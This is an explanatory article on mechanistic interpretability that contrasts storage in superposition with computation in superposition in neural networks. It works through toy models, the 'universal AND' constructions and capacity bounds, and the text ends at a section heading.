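# Computation in superposition and storage in superposition: what the difference means for interpreting neural networks

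## What separates storing features in superposition from computing with them?

Superposition means that a layer of a neural network holds more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the picture shows a car". The idea is central to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behavior. Researchers in the field use the word for two different things. Storage in superposition, which many papers call representation in superposition, means that a layer keeps the values of many features in a small space so that later layers can recover them. Computation in superposition means that a layer computes new values from the old ones, and more of them than it has units. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes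 storage as fairly well understood by now, but not computation.

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's output for a given input is its activation vector. In many layers, each number in that vector comes from a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In this literature, that function is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Other layers output plain weighted sums. These layers have dimensions, one per number in the output, but strictly speaking no neurons, because they apply no nonlinear function.

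Some neurons stand for a single feature, but more often a feature seems to correspond to a direction in the space of activation vectors, meaning that the network adds a multiple of one fixed vector when the feature is present. The activation vector is then the sum of these contributions. Unlike separate neurons, directions can overlap, which makes superposition possible.

### Five features in two dimensions

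Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when overlap occurs. In one version, the network must compress the values of five features into two numbers and then reconstruct the original five. The two numbers form the vector h = Wx, where x contains the five feature values and each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. The output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b). To recover a feature, the output layer takes a weighted sum of the two numbers in h, using the feature's direction as the weights. A set of weights used to recover a feature is called a read-off vector.

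What the network learns depends on sparsity, meaning how few features are active at once. If all five features are usually active, training keeps the two most important, puts them at right angles, and drops the other three. If the features matter equally and each is active on only 5% of inputs, the network keeps all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Say the first feature points along (1, 0) and its neighbour along (0.31, 0.95). Their overlap is the product of the two vectors, 1 × 0.31 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.31. Now let the first feature be active with value 1 and the others be absent, so that h = (1, 0). The read-off for the first feature gives 1, as it should. The read-off for its neighbour gives 0.31, although the neighbour is absent, and the two features on the far side of the pentagon come out at −0.81. This error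 is interference. The ReLU disposes of the negative readings at no cost. The positive ones take a little more: a negative bias pushes them below zero, and longer feature directions make up for what the bias takes off the true reading. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature of value 1 comes back as about 1 and the rest as zero. (A lone feature of value 0.5 comes back as 0.27, so the repair is imperfect.)

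Errors arise when two features are active together. If the first feature and the third, which sits two corners along, are both on, their directions add up to (0.19, 0.59), the same vector that the second feature would produce alone with value 0.62. The network's readout is then higher for the absent feature than for either of the present ones, and no decoder could correct this, because the two situations produce the same vector. Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each of the five features is active independently on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 2.3% of them. Real layers also have many more dimensions than a plane, so a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, with overlaps far below 0.31. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, accordingly defines superposition as a layer of dimension n linearly representing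 many more than n features.

The test for storage is whether the old values can be read back. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) counts a feature as recovered if some fixed procedure, applied to the activation vector, returns its value to within a chosen error on every input in a chosen set. The paper also separates two claims that earlier writers often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of scaled feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature's value can also be recovered by a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. These weights form a read-off vector, which need not point in the feature's own direction. For example, if the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a read-off vector for "cat" that is perpendicular to "happy" still recovers "cat" perfectly. The overlap between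 each read-off vector and the directions of the other features has to be small. In a plane, it can be zero for every feature when there are two features, but not when there are five.

How much a layer stores therefore depends on how it is read. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They store two yes-or-no features in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. A ReLU of that number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU of its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, because the number is then zero. If each feature is on for 5% of inputs, independently, this method accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are.

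### What perfect storage leaves undone

Even when a layer stores two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, in separate dimensions with no interference, a weighted sum of its activations cannot compute "x₁ AND x₂". Any weighted sum plus a constant, g, satisfies g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1) − g(0,0). The AND is 0 in all three cases on the right, so a g that gets those right must also give 0 for (1,1), where the answer should be 1. Spreading the error evenly over the four cases reduces the largest error to 1/4, the smallest possible. Extra dimensions do not help, because as long as the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, a weighted sum of activations is still a weighted sum of features, and the same equation applies.

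A threshold can compute the AND of two features, since x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 only when both are on. But a threshold is a nonlinear operation, and each neuron provides only one. For yes-or-no inputs, a neuron computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives exactly the AND. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) treat using one such neuron per pair as the naive solution to improve on. With 100 inputs, it requires 4,950 neurons. They call the task of computing every pair's AND with far fewer neurons "universal AND".

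If two features are stored poorly, a layer may be unable to compute their AND even when it has neurons available. Hänni and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a stored feature can meet. The stronger condition requires that a weighted sum of the activations give the feature's value to within a small fixed error. The weaker one requires only that a flat boundary separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it, by any margin, however thin. The weaker condition is the more common definition of a linearly represented feature, but two features can meet it even when no MLP layer (a matrix of weights, a row of neurons, a second matrix) can make their AND separable by a flat boundary.

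Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives an example with 16 coloured shapes. Four on-off neurons can form 16 patterns, enough to give each coloured shape its own. But a neuron in the next layer cannot in general use a weighted sum to pick out a colour or a shape from these patterns. If each coloured shape had its own neuron instead, the next-layer neuron could pick out any set of coloured shapes this way. Both codes hold the same information, but the second lets the next layer do more with it in a single step.

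*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) defines computation in superposition as a network implementing more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinearities, when its inputs are sparse. In the paper's task, a layer with 50 ReLU neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. The definition counts only nonlinear functions because even two numbers have unlimited weighted sums, and computing them requires no nonlinearities. The layer must also do reasonably well on all 100 features, because it could otherwise compute 50 of them exactly and ignore the rest without sharing any neurons.

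A fair count of the functions a network computes has to leave out those that are weighted sums of the others. If one neuron computes the AND of x₁ and x₂, and both inputs remain readable alongside it, weighted sums also give the OR (x₁ + x₂ − AND) and the exclusive or (x₁ + x₂ − 2 × AND). One neuron then yields three nonlinear functions, even though nothing is in superposition in any interesting sense.

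By this standard the pentagon network hardly computes. Its two-dimensional layer has no nonlinearity, and the five ReLUs at its output, one for each feature, only remove interference to recover the five input values. Hänni and colleagues say the model involves almost no computation. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* makes the same criticism, that the model shows how to compress variables and read them out, but not how to compute on them while they stay compressed. This matters because if every stored feature needed its own ReLU in the next layer, that layer would need as many neurons as there are features, and the benefit of storing them in a smaller space would be lost there.

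Elhage and colleagues themselves distinguished storage from computation, and the same paper includes a second experiment meant to demonstrate computation, in which a network has to output the absolute value of each feature. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature. They gave a network 40 hidden neurons for 100 features and found that, with sparse enough inputs, single neurons came to serve several features. The network still passes its output through another 100 ReLUs, one per feature, to remove negative interference, so it saves neurons only in the hidden layer.

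### Inputs, neurons and outputs

In the absolute-value network, each of the 100 inputs and each of the 100 outputs has its own dimension. Only the neurons in between handle more than one input each. Researchers disagree over whether this is enough to count as computation in superposition.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) count a network as computing in superposition only if its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition, because they say this is true of a layer inside a real network. They criticize the earliest theoretical work for compressing only the neurons. Their opening paragraphs use a looser definition that includes any network with more features than neurons, and so would include the pentagon. Hänni and colleagues prove one theorem for inputs on separate dimensions and another for inputs that overlap.

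Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, instead uses "computation in superposition" for working on features that already overlap, and "compressed computation" for computing with too few nonlinearities. The second term comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which adopted it for a different reason. That paper raised the suspicion that its network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should, but could not confirm this, and used a separate term to avoid confusion. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* returns to simply comparing the number of functions with the number of neurons. In its experiments, training reached the same solution whether the inputs were separate or lay along slightly overlapping directions. This is a mild test, though, because the embedding comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*,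 where 100 features were spread over 1,000 dimensions.

| Work | Inputs | Neurons | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, absolute value | separate | shared | separate |
| Hänni and colleagues | separate or overlapping | shared | overlapping |
| Adler and Shavit | overlapping | shared | overlapping |
| Newgas | separate | shared | separate, after a read-out layer |

The definitions disagree less about outputs than they appear to. If weighted sums can read 100 functions from the activations of 50 neurons, then the 100 read-off vectors lie in a 50-dimensional space, so the results are already in superposition, whatever the next layer does with them. The disagreement about inputs matters more, because overlapping inputs introduce interference before the neurons compute anything. Shared neurons are the only element common to all these definitions, so it seems best to reserve "computation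 in superposition" for the sharing and to state separately how the inputs are represented.

### Polysemantic neurons, and facts "stored" in the weights

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties. Such neurons are very common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to describe the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Short descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. The post argues that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it, so a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition.

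A neuron can respond to several features even when those features don't interfere with each other. For example, two neurons might each represent one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so interference is zero, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that a definition of superposition should refer to overlaps between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged. No rotation can remove the interference in the pentagon, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions.

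Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there, although every feature could have had its own dimension. A feature can also seem polysemantic because the observer doesn't recognize the concept it represents. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. It goes up with warmth and also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it "must be polysemantic". Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, although any layer that does must have some neurons that respond to more than one feature.

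The word "stored" also misleads. When people say that a language model has stored the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they mean that its weights, the numbers set by training, enable it to answer the question. Storage in superposition is about activation vectors, which hold the features active on the current input. When a model processes "The capital of Australia is", an early activation vector may well hold "Australia" and "capital", but usually not yet "Canberra". A later layer has to produce "Canberra" when both of the other features are present but not when only one is, which is very nearly an AND. Recalling a fact is therefore usually a computation, although the vector for a single word may carry some facts about the word from the start. This makes a model that fits a great many facts into few neurons a candidate for computation in superposition.

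Adler and Shavit also distinguish these senses. They contrast their problem with network memorisation, the study of how many arbitrary input-output pairs a network's parameters can hold. One could treat universal AND as a memorisation task by listing the right answers for every permitted input, but the list quickly becomes absurdly long. With 100 features and five active at a time, it has about 75 million entries for only 4,950 pairwise AND functions.

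The distinction matters for explaining a network because even a complete list of its features would describe what each layer contains but not the operations that turn one layer's contents into the next's. If many of those operations use the same neurons, examining the neurons one at a time will not reveal them either.

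## How can a layer compute more functions than it has neurons?

A layer can compute more functions than it has neurons by assigning each function a group of neurons and letting the groups overlap. A hand-built network that recognizes eight athletes is small enough to check on paper.

### Eight names, six neurons

The network receives one of eight first names and one of eight last names. Each name has its own input, which is 1 when the name is present and 0 otherwise. The network has to accept the eight pairs that name real athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan, and reject the other 56. Recognizing an athlete means computing an AND. For Peyton Manning, the first name must be Peyton and the last name must be Manning. With one neuron per athlete, the task would take eight neurons.

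Six neurons are enough. They form three pairs, 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6, and each athlete is assigned one neuron from each pair. This allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so every athlete gets a different group of three neurons, called a codeword. Ruth has neurons 1, 2 and 3, Manning has 1, 3 and 5, and Jordan has 4, 5 and 6. Each neuron belongs to four codewords. An athlete's first and last names each feed all three neurons in that athlete's codeword with weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs 1 if it receives both a first name and a last name, and 0 otherwise. The output layer adds up the six neurons' outputs, subtracts 2.5, and accepts the name if the result is positive.

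| Input | Neurons that output 1 | Sum minus 2.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 0.5 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | −0.5 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | none | −2.5 | not famous |

"Peyton" feeds neurons 1, 3 and 5, and "Ruth" feeds neurons 1, 2 and 3. Neurons 1 and 3 receive input from both names and fire, although there is no athlete called Peyton Ruth. Each of those two neurons is wrong on its own, and only the count of firing neurons corrects the error, because it reaches only 2. With "Babe Jordan", each neuron receives input from exactly one name, so none of them fires.

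Each pair of neurons supplies one binary digit of an athlete's number, so a list of n athletes needs 2 log₂ n neurons. Four athletes need four neurons, which saves nothing, but 64 athletes need only 12, with a threshold of 5.5.

The six outputs also identify the athlete. When the input is "Peyton Manning", the average of Manning's three neurons is 1. The average of Ruth's three neurons is 2/3, because two of them are on, and Jordan's average is 1/3. Of the seven absent athletes, three have an average of 2/3, three have 1/3 and one has 0. These athletes' nonzero averages are interference. Unlike the interference in the pentagon network, which came from overlapping stored directions, this interference comes entirely from sharing neurons, because every name has its own input and nothing overlaps until the neurons combine the names.

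The code also depends on sparsity. Suppose the input contains two athletes, Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan. Ruth's names switch on neurons 1, 2 and 3, and Jordan's switch on 4, 5 and 6. All six neurons then output 1, so all eight athletes have a reading of 1.

### A smaller network that computes less

Two neurons can produce the same classification if each first name has a number and the matching last name has its negative: Babe +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, Michael +3 and Jordan −3, and so on. If t is the sum for the two names in the input, one neuron computes ReLU(t) and the other computes ReLU(−t). For a real athlete, the numbers cancel and both neurons output 0. "Peyton Ruth" gives t = 1, which activates the first neuron, and "Babe Jordan" gives t = −2, which activates the second. The output layer classifies the name as a real athlete's only if both neurons output 0. This works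 for any number of athletes, as long as no two share a first name or a last name.

The two neurons compute only one function, whether the name is famous, although they look far more efficient than the six-neuron code. Manning and Ruth produce the same two zeros, so no later layer can tell them apart. Nothing is in superposition here, because there are two neurons for one function. In the six-neuron network, eight different ANDs can be read from the same six numbers. A network could classify a thousand names correctly with two neurons while computing a single yes-or-no function, so the number of facts it gets right doesn't show how many functions it computes.

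The subtraction trick also needs precise weights, since the numbers must cancel. In a trained two-neuron version, randomly changing each weight by about 10% lowered the accuracy, although more training restored it. When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the eight names, it mixed the two strategies. A couple of its neurons additively provided evidence for real names, and others formed pairs that provided evidence against wrong combinations by cancellation.

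### How exact does a reading have to be?

A reading of 2/3 for an absent athlete is harmless if the next step is a threshold, but it would be a serious error for a layer that adds up several such readings. Such a layer needs the stricter of the two standards that Hänni and colleagues distinguish. Features f₁, …, f_m are ε-linearly represented in the activation vector a(x) if each feature k has a read-off vector r_k (which may include a constant) such that

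|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε

for every permitted input x. The bound applies to the worst input, so a layer cannot meet it by being right on average.

For an AND, only values of ε below 1/4 are interesting, because a weighted sum of the two inputs gets within 1/4 without any neurons. An error of that size loses information that a later layer needs. Suppose that layer has to count how many of "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and x₄" are true. Adding the two best weighted sums gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which doesn't depend on how the inputs are paired. It equals 1/2 both when only x₁ and x₂ are on, where the count should be 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are on, where it should be 0.

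The athletes' code does not meet the standard. Subtracting 1/3 from every reading gives 2/3 for the athlete who is present and at most 1/3 for the others, and no other choice of weights brings the largest error below 1/3. The six neurons still make it possible to accept "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" while rejecting "Babe Manning" and "Peyton Ruth", which a weighted sum of the names cannot do. In any such sum, the scores of the first two names add up to the same total as the scores of the other two, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

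The weaker standard, separability by a flat boundary, can give wrong results when another neuron uses the feature. A neuron that computes ReLU(reading 1 + reading 2 − 1) gives the AND of two features if each reading is close to 0 or 1. Under the weaker standard, a feature that is present might read 0.001 on one input and 5 on another. A reading of 5 would make the neuron fire even if the second feature were absent, and a little interference would hide a reading of 0.001.

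Hänni and colleagues illustrate this with a square. The inputs are points (u, v) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is present when u is above 0 and the other when v is above 0, so for each feature a straight line separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. The AND of the two features is 1 at (0.001, 0.5) and 0 at (−0.001, 0.5), although these points are only 0.002 apart, and other such pairs are arbitrarily close together. An MLP layer's output is continuous, so no such layer can approximate the AND across the whole square to within any ε smaller than 1/2.

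They also draw the stronger conclusion from this example that no MLP layer can even make the AND separable by a flat boundary, which seems to go too far. The smaller of u and v is above 0 exactly when both features are present, and three neurons can compute it as ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(u − v). (The stronger conclusion does hold in a more contrived case, where one feature counts as present on its boundary line and the other does not.) Separability is too weak because the thin margin leaves no room for interference, which is always present in a network that shares neurons.

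### Computing every pair at once

In the athletes' network, two codewords can share two of their three neurons. Codewords that overlap by a smaller fraction would give smaller errors. One way to get them is to connect each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs.

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, posed the universal AND task, a harder problem than a fixed list of names, and used this idea to solve it. As an example of a useful AND, they suggested that a vision network might recognize a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top". Hänni and colleagues later turned their solution into formal theorems.

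Suppose a layer has d neurons and m yes-or-no inputs, at most s of which are on at once. Each input connects to each neuron independently with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron with N active inputs then outputs N − 1, or 0 if N is 0, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To read "x₁ and x₂", we average the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs. These neurons serve as the pair's codeword, although nobody assigned them to it.

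If a layer has 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and each input connects to 10% of the neurons, then each neuron receives about 10 inputs, which form about 50 pairs. This gives about 10 neurons from which to read the AND of each of the 4,950 possible pairs. With 10,000 inputs, there are about 50 million pairs. If 100,000 neurons each connect to 2% of these inputs, there are about 40 neurons for every pair and about 500 times as many ANDs as neurons.

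The error in a reading depends on how many members of the pair are on:

- **Both are on.** Every neuron in the codeword receives at least 2 and outputs at least 1, so the reading is never too low. It is too high if some other active input happens to connect to some of the same neurons. Each of the s − 2 other active inputs adds p to the average.
- **One is on.** A neuron in the codeword receives 1 from it, which the bias cancels. It fires only if it also connects to another active input. The reading should be 0 and averages (s − 1)p.
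- **Neither is on.** A neuron fires only if it connects to at least two other active inputs, which happens to a fraction of about p²s(s − 1)/2 of them.

With three inputs on, the average readings come out as follows.

| Members of the pair that are on | Correct value | 1,000 neurons, p = 0.1 | 100,000 neurons, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| one | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| neither | 0 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

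Some pairs read well above the average by chance. In the smaller network, when three inputs are active, 291 pairs contain one active and one inactive input. About 4% of these pairs, roughly a dozen, read 0.5 or more because several of their roughly 10 neurons happen to connect to another active input. By comparison, only three pairs have a true AND. Readings vary less in the larger network because it averages over more neurons for each pair.

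Interference is proportional to p, so fewer connections mean less interference. But a pair shares only about p²d neurons, and if p is too small, some pairs share none and can't be read. Hänni and colleagues set p = log² m/√d, which gives every pair about log⁴ m neurons regardless of d, while the interference shrinks as the layer grows. The rest of the proof shows that every group of neurons is likely to be close to its expected size. The chance that any one group is far from that size falls faster than any power of m. The number of groups to check is only a fixed power of m, so the chance that any of them fails is also small.

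The proof uses random weights, but the randomness is not essential. A network drawn this way will almost certainly work, and its weights are fixed once drawn. Hänni and colleagues also prove that if a layer is wide enough and has normally distributed random weights, both positive and negative, every AND can already be read from it. Constructing the read-off vectors does require knowing the weights, because they depend on which neurons connect to both inputs.

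### What the bound says about real sizes

By the theorem, for any fixed s and ε, and for large enough m, a single layer can ε-linearly represent all pairwise ANDs with on the order of log⁸ m/ε² neurons. This width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning that it grows like a power of log m. Using one neuron per pair would require about m²/2 neurons. Increasing m from a thousand inputs to a million multiplies the number of pairs by about a million but only doubles log m, so the bound on the width grows by a factor of 2⁸ = 256.

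However, growth rates are a poor guide to the number of neurons needed at any particular size. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs, log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Accounting for accuracy multiplies this by 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, that factor is 100, which brings the total to 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If the unstated constant in the bound is 1, the construction needs fewer neurons than one per pair only above about three million inputs.

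The formula for p also does not work well at small sizes. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, log² m/√d gives p = 0.67 with natural logarithms. The readout for a pair with one member on and two other inputs active would then average 1.3 instead of 0.

These figures reflect a proof written for very large m more than the method itself. The network with 100,000 neurons for 50 million pairs uses the same design with p chosen by hand, and its average errors are a few hundredths. It does not meet the theorem's condition for small ε, which covers every pair on every permitted input, but a trained network may not need such a guarantee. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni expected real models to use something importantly different to keep errors low at finite size. Newgas estimates that a dense code, in which every neuron draws on every input, has smaller errors than this sparse one when few inputs are on.

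Three other conditions limit the result more than the size of the constants does. The first is that the inputs must be yes-or-no values. An input of 2 would by itself fire every neuron it connects to, and two inputs of 0.5 would fire none. Hänni and colleagues list graded and many-valued features as an open problem.

The number of active inputs must also stay fixed while m grows. The interference is about sp, so if twice as many inputs are on, p must be halved to keep the interference constant. The layer then needs four times as many neurons for each pair to keep its codeword. In the example with 10,000 inputs, having 25 active inputs would raise the average reading of a pair with one member on from 0.04 to 0.48. The authors say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

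Finally, the theorem only says that suitable weights exist. It gives no reason to think that training finds them.

### When the inputs already overlap

So far, every input has had its own dimension. In a real network, a layer's inputs would often be in superposition too. Hänni and colleagues adapt the construction to this case without adding a layer. If the stored features have nearly perpendicular directions, a weighted sum approximately recovers each one. Connecting the recovered features to the neurons is another weighted sum, so one matrix can do both steps. The neurons then receive roughly what they did when each input had its own dimension.

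Two random directions in a space with d dimensions are only roughly orthogonal, and typically overlap by about 1/√d. Because of this overlap, a neuron that connects to pm features picks up a small error from each of them whenever any feature is active. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so they add up to about √(pm/d). Once pm reaches d, the total error is as large as a real signal, and the errors alone can make neurons fire. Since p is roughly 1/√d, that happens when m is about d^1.5.

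The abstract of the paper by Hänni and colleagues says that a layer needs a width of about m^(2/3) to compute with m stored features. The theorem in the body of the paper gives a better figure, √m/ε² times logarithmic factors, and a corollary based on random weights allows m to be any fixed power of d. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000, leaving out the logarithmic factors and the accuracy term ε. The paper does not reconcile these figures, but all of them are far smaller than the number of pairs, and even the least favourable lets a layer compute with features, neurons and results all in superposition.

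The weakest step in the simple estimate is the assumption that errors cancel. It treats overlaps between directions as noise, but the directions in any one network are fixed. If a neuron connects to many features whose directions point partly the same way as another feature's, it will misfire every time that other feature is active. This is rare when directions are random, but whether it is also rare when they are trained is a separate question.

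In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of overlapping inputs from the effect of sharing neurons. They store m yes-or-no features along random directions in d dimensions, with exactly k of them on, and give each pairwise AND its own threshold neuron. The neurons share only the stored vector, so the only unknown is how large d must be. Their formulas include constants, and for a million features with 20 on at a time they give between about 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions, depending on where the threshold is set and how mistakes are counted. A few thousand dimensions therefore hold enough information to compute all 500 billion ANDs, and a layer runs out of neurons before it runs out of dimensions.

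Part of that range comes from the choice of threshold. Pairs with only one feature on vastly outnumber pairs with both on, so a reading of 1 has many more chances to drift above the threshold than a reading of 2 has to drift below it. Moving the threshold from the midpoint of 1.5 towards 2 therefore reduces the required width, by a factor of four in the limit where k is very small compared with m.

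The rest of the range depends on whether we require the expected number of errors to approach zero or all the outputs to be correct with near certainty. The first requirement can be harder to meet because errors come in clusters. One badly read feature can cause errors in many of the pairs it belongs to. Clustering should also affect networks in which pairs share neurons, since a misfiring neuron affects the reading of every pair that uses it.

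### Choosing which functions to compute

A layer that computes the AND of every pair of its m inputs produces about m²/2 features. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni note that if the layer has as many inputs as neurons, this is already too many features for a second layer of the same kind to take as input. They therefore also give a version that computes the ANDs of only selected pairs. Each selected pair is assigned a small random set of neurons, and each input connects to every neuron assigned to a pair that includes it.

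This is the athletes' network with random codewords in place of the binary ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it can compute about as many ANDs as the layer has weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so the limit is on the order of a million ANDs, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neuron. But an input that appears in very many pairs ends up connected to most of the neurons and interferes with the other ANDs. Hänni and colleagues handle this by splitting the list of pairs into groups with balanced loads.

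Functions of more than two inputs need only small changes. For an AND of three inputs, the bias becomes −2, so a neuron fires when three of its inputs are on, and the reading averages the neurons that connect to all three. Three inputs share fewer neurons than two do. In the network with 100,000 neurons and p = 0.02, three inputs share an average of 0.8 neurons, so many triples could not be read at all. Raising p to 0.1 gives each triple about 100 neurons but increases interference.

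Once a layer can compute larger ANDs, weighted sums of ANDs give every other yes-or-no function of a few inputs. For example, "x and y but not z" is AND(x, y) − AND(x, y, z). The number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and their errors add up, so the method suits functions of three or four inputs much better than functions of twenty.

The choice of nonlinearity also matters. For yes-or-no values, x₁ AND x₂ is the product x₁x₂, and neurons that square their input can compute products exactly, because 4x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)². Suppose the features lie along nearly perpendicular directions in r dimensions. The product of any two read-offs is a weighted sum of products of the r coordinates, and about r² squaring neurons can compute all of those. The same neurons therefore work for every pair of features, however many features there are. The number of nearly perpendicular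 directions grows exponentially with r, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of neurons. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni could not match this with ReLU neurons when the inputs overlap, and they did not know whether squaring has a real advantage or whether they had missed a better ReLU design.

### Are the pairs really what the layer computes?

A sceptic could describe the random network without invoking superposition. Each neuron computes one function, whether at least two of its inputs are on, so d neurons compute d functions. This description is also much shorter. In the network with 10,000 inputs, listing the inputs of every neuron takes 20 million entries, about 200 per neuron, while listing the neurons for every pair of inputs takes 2 billion.

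Both descriptions are of the same weights, so the layer alone doesn't determine which one to use. If a neuron's 200 inputs were all signs of a dog, and the next layer used that neuron's output directly, it would be natural to describe the layer neuron by neuron. If the 200 inputs have nothing in common and the next layer averages 40 neurons to determine whether wheels and windows are both present, then the network uses the AND, which doesn't appear in the description of any single neuron. The number of functions a layer computes in superposition therefore depends partly on how later layers use its output.

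## How much more does computing cost than storing, and can it be repeated over many layers?

The number of dimensions needed to store m features grows with log m, as long as few features are active at once. The number of neurons needed to compute m′ new features grows at least as fast as √m′, if one architecture must be able to produce them in any order. Adler and Shavit call the difference an "exponential gap". How much it matters for a layer of a few thousand neurons depends on constants that the growth rates leave out. Computing over many layers adds a further difficulty, because errors in reading features at each layer carry over to the next.

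### Why storage needs so few dimensions

Random directions in d dimensions rarely overlap by much more than the typical 1/√d. The chance that an overlap exceeds a fixed value t is at most about e^(−dt²/2). A set of m directions has about m²/2 pairs, so all the overlaps are likely to stay below t once d is a little more than 4 ln m/t². Squaring the number of features therefore only doubles the number of dimensions needed. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) generalizes this: any m points can be mapped into on the order of log m dimensions with the distances between them almost unchanged. Perpendicular unit vectors are all √2 apart, so if their distances hardly change, they stay nearly perpendicular.

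The accuracy of reading a feature depends on the total error from all the active features. Suppose ten of the m features are on, each with value 1 and a random direction. We read a feature along its own direction and call it present if the result is above 1/2. For an absent feature, the result is the sum of ten overlaps, which has a typical size of √(10/d) and exceeds 1/2 with a chance of at most e^(−d/80). Setting this bound to 1/m gives d = 80 ln m, or about 1,100 dimensions for a million features and 1,700 for a billion.

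At these widths, about 7% of inputs still produce at least one wrong reading among the million features, and about 6% do among the billion. Ten active features can be chosen from a million in more than 10^53 ways, and applying the same estimate to all of them at once gives about 11,000 dimensions for correct readings on every possible input. A layer with enough outputs can have a low average error and still fail on most inputs. Li and colleagues describe one that does so even though its expected share of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹.

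### Counting the tasks

Adler and Shavit's lower bound for computing comes from counting the different tasks one architecture must be able to perform when only its weights change, not from interference. For a fixed list of m′ pairs of inputs, the network must deliver the AND of each pair at a numbered output. The ANDs can be assigned to the outputs in m′! different orders, and each order is a different task. Each task needs different weights, so the weights must have at least m′! possible settings. For example, three ANDs have six orders, so two bits of weights are too few because they have only four settings.

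In general the weights need log₂(m′!) bits, which is about m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44). A few orders may have shorter descriptions, but fewer than one in a thousand can save more than ten bits, because there are too few short strings to give each order its own.

The argument also works when the network makes some mistakes, provided the test inputs are chosen carefully. On most inputs with two active features, nearly every AND in a short list is 0, so a network that always answers 0 would score well without computing anything. Adler and Shavit therefore test only m′ inputs, each with exactly one of the listed pairs switched on. If the network may fail on a fraction ε of these inputs, two orders that disagree on more than 2ε of them still need different weights. There are at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders of which every two disagree that much, so the number of bits needed still grows like m′ log m′.

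Converting the bound on bits into a bound on neurons requires also assuming that the network consists of a fixed number of n × n matrices and that each weight has a fixed number of bits. Then n² must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′, so n must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). This means n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound holds for any activation function because the argument only counts the possible settings of the weights.

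The same bound holds when the network computes no ANDs and only moves m features to new positions. The bound therefore comes from the need to specify which output goes where, not from nonlinearity. Storage seems to need far fewer resources than computation partly because a random code works for any set of features, so the weights don't have to specify anything in particular.

### A million and a billion features

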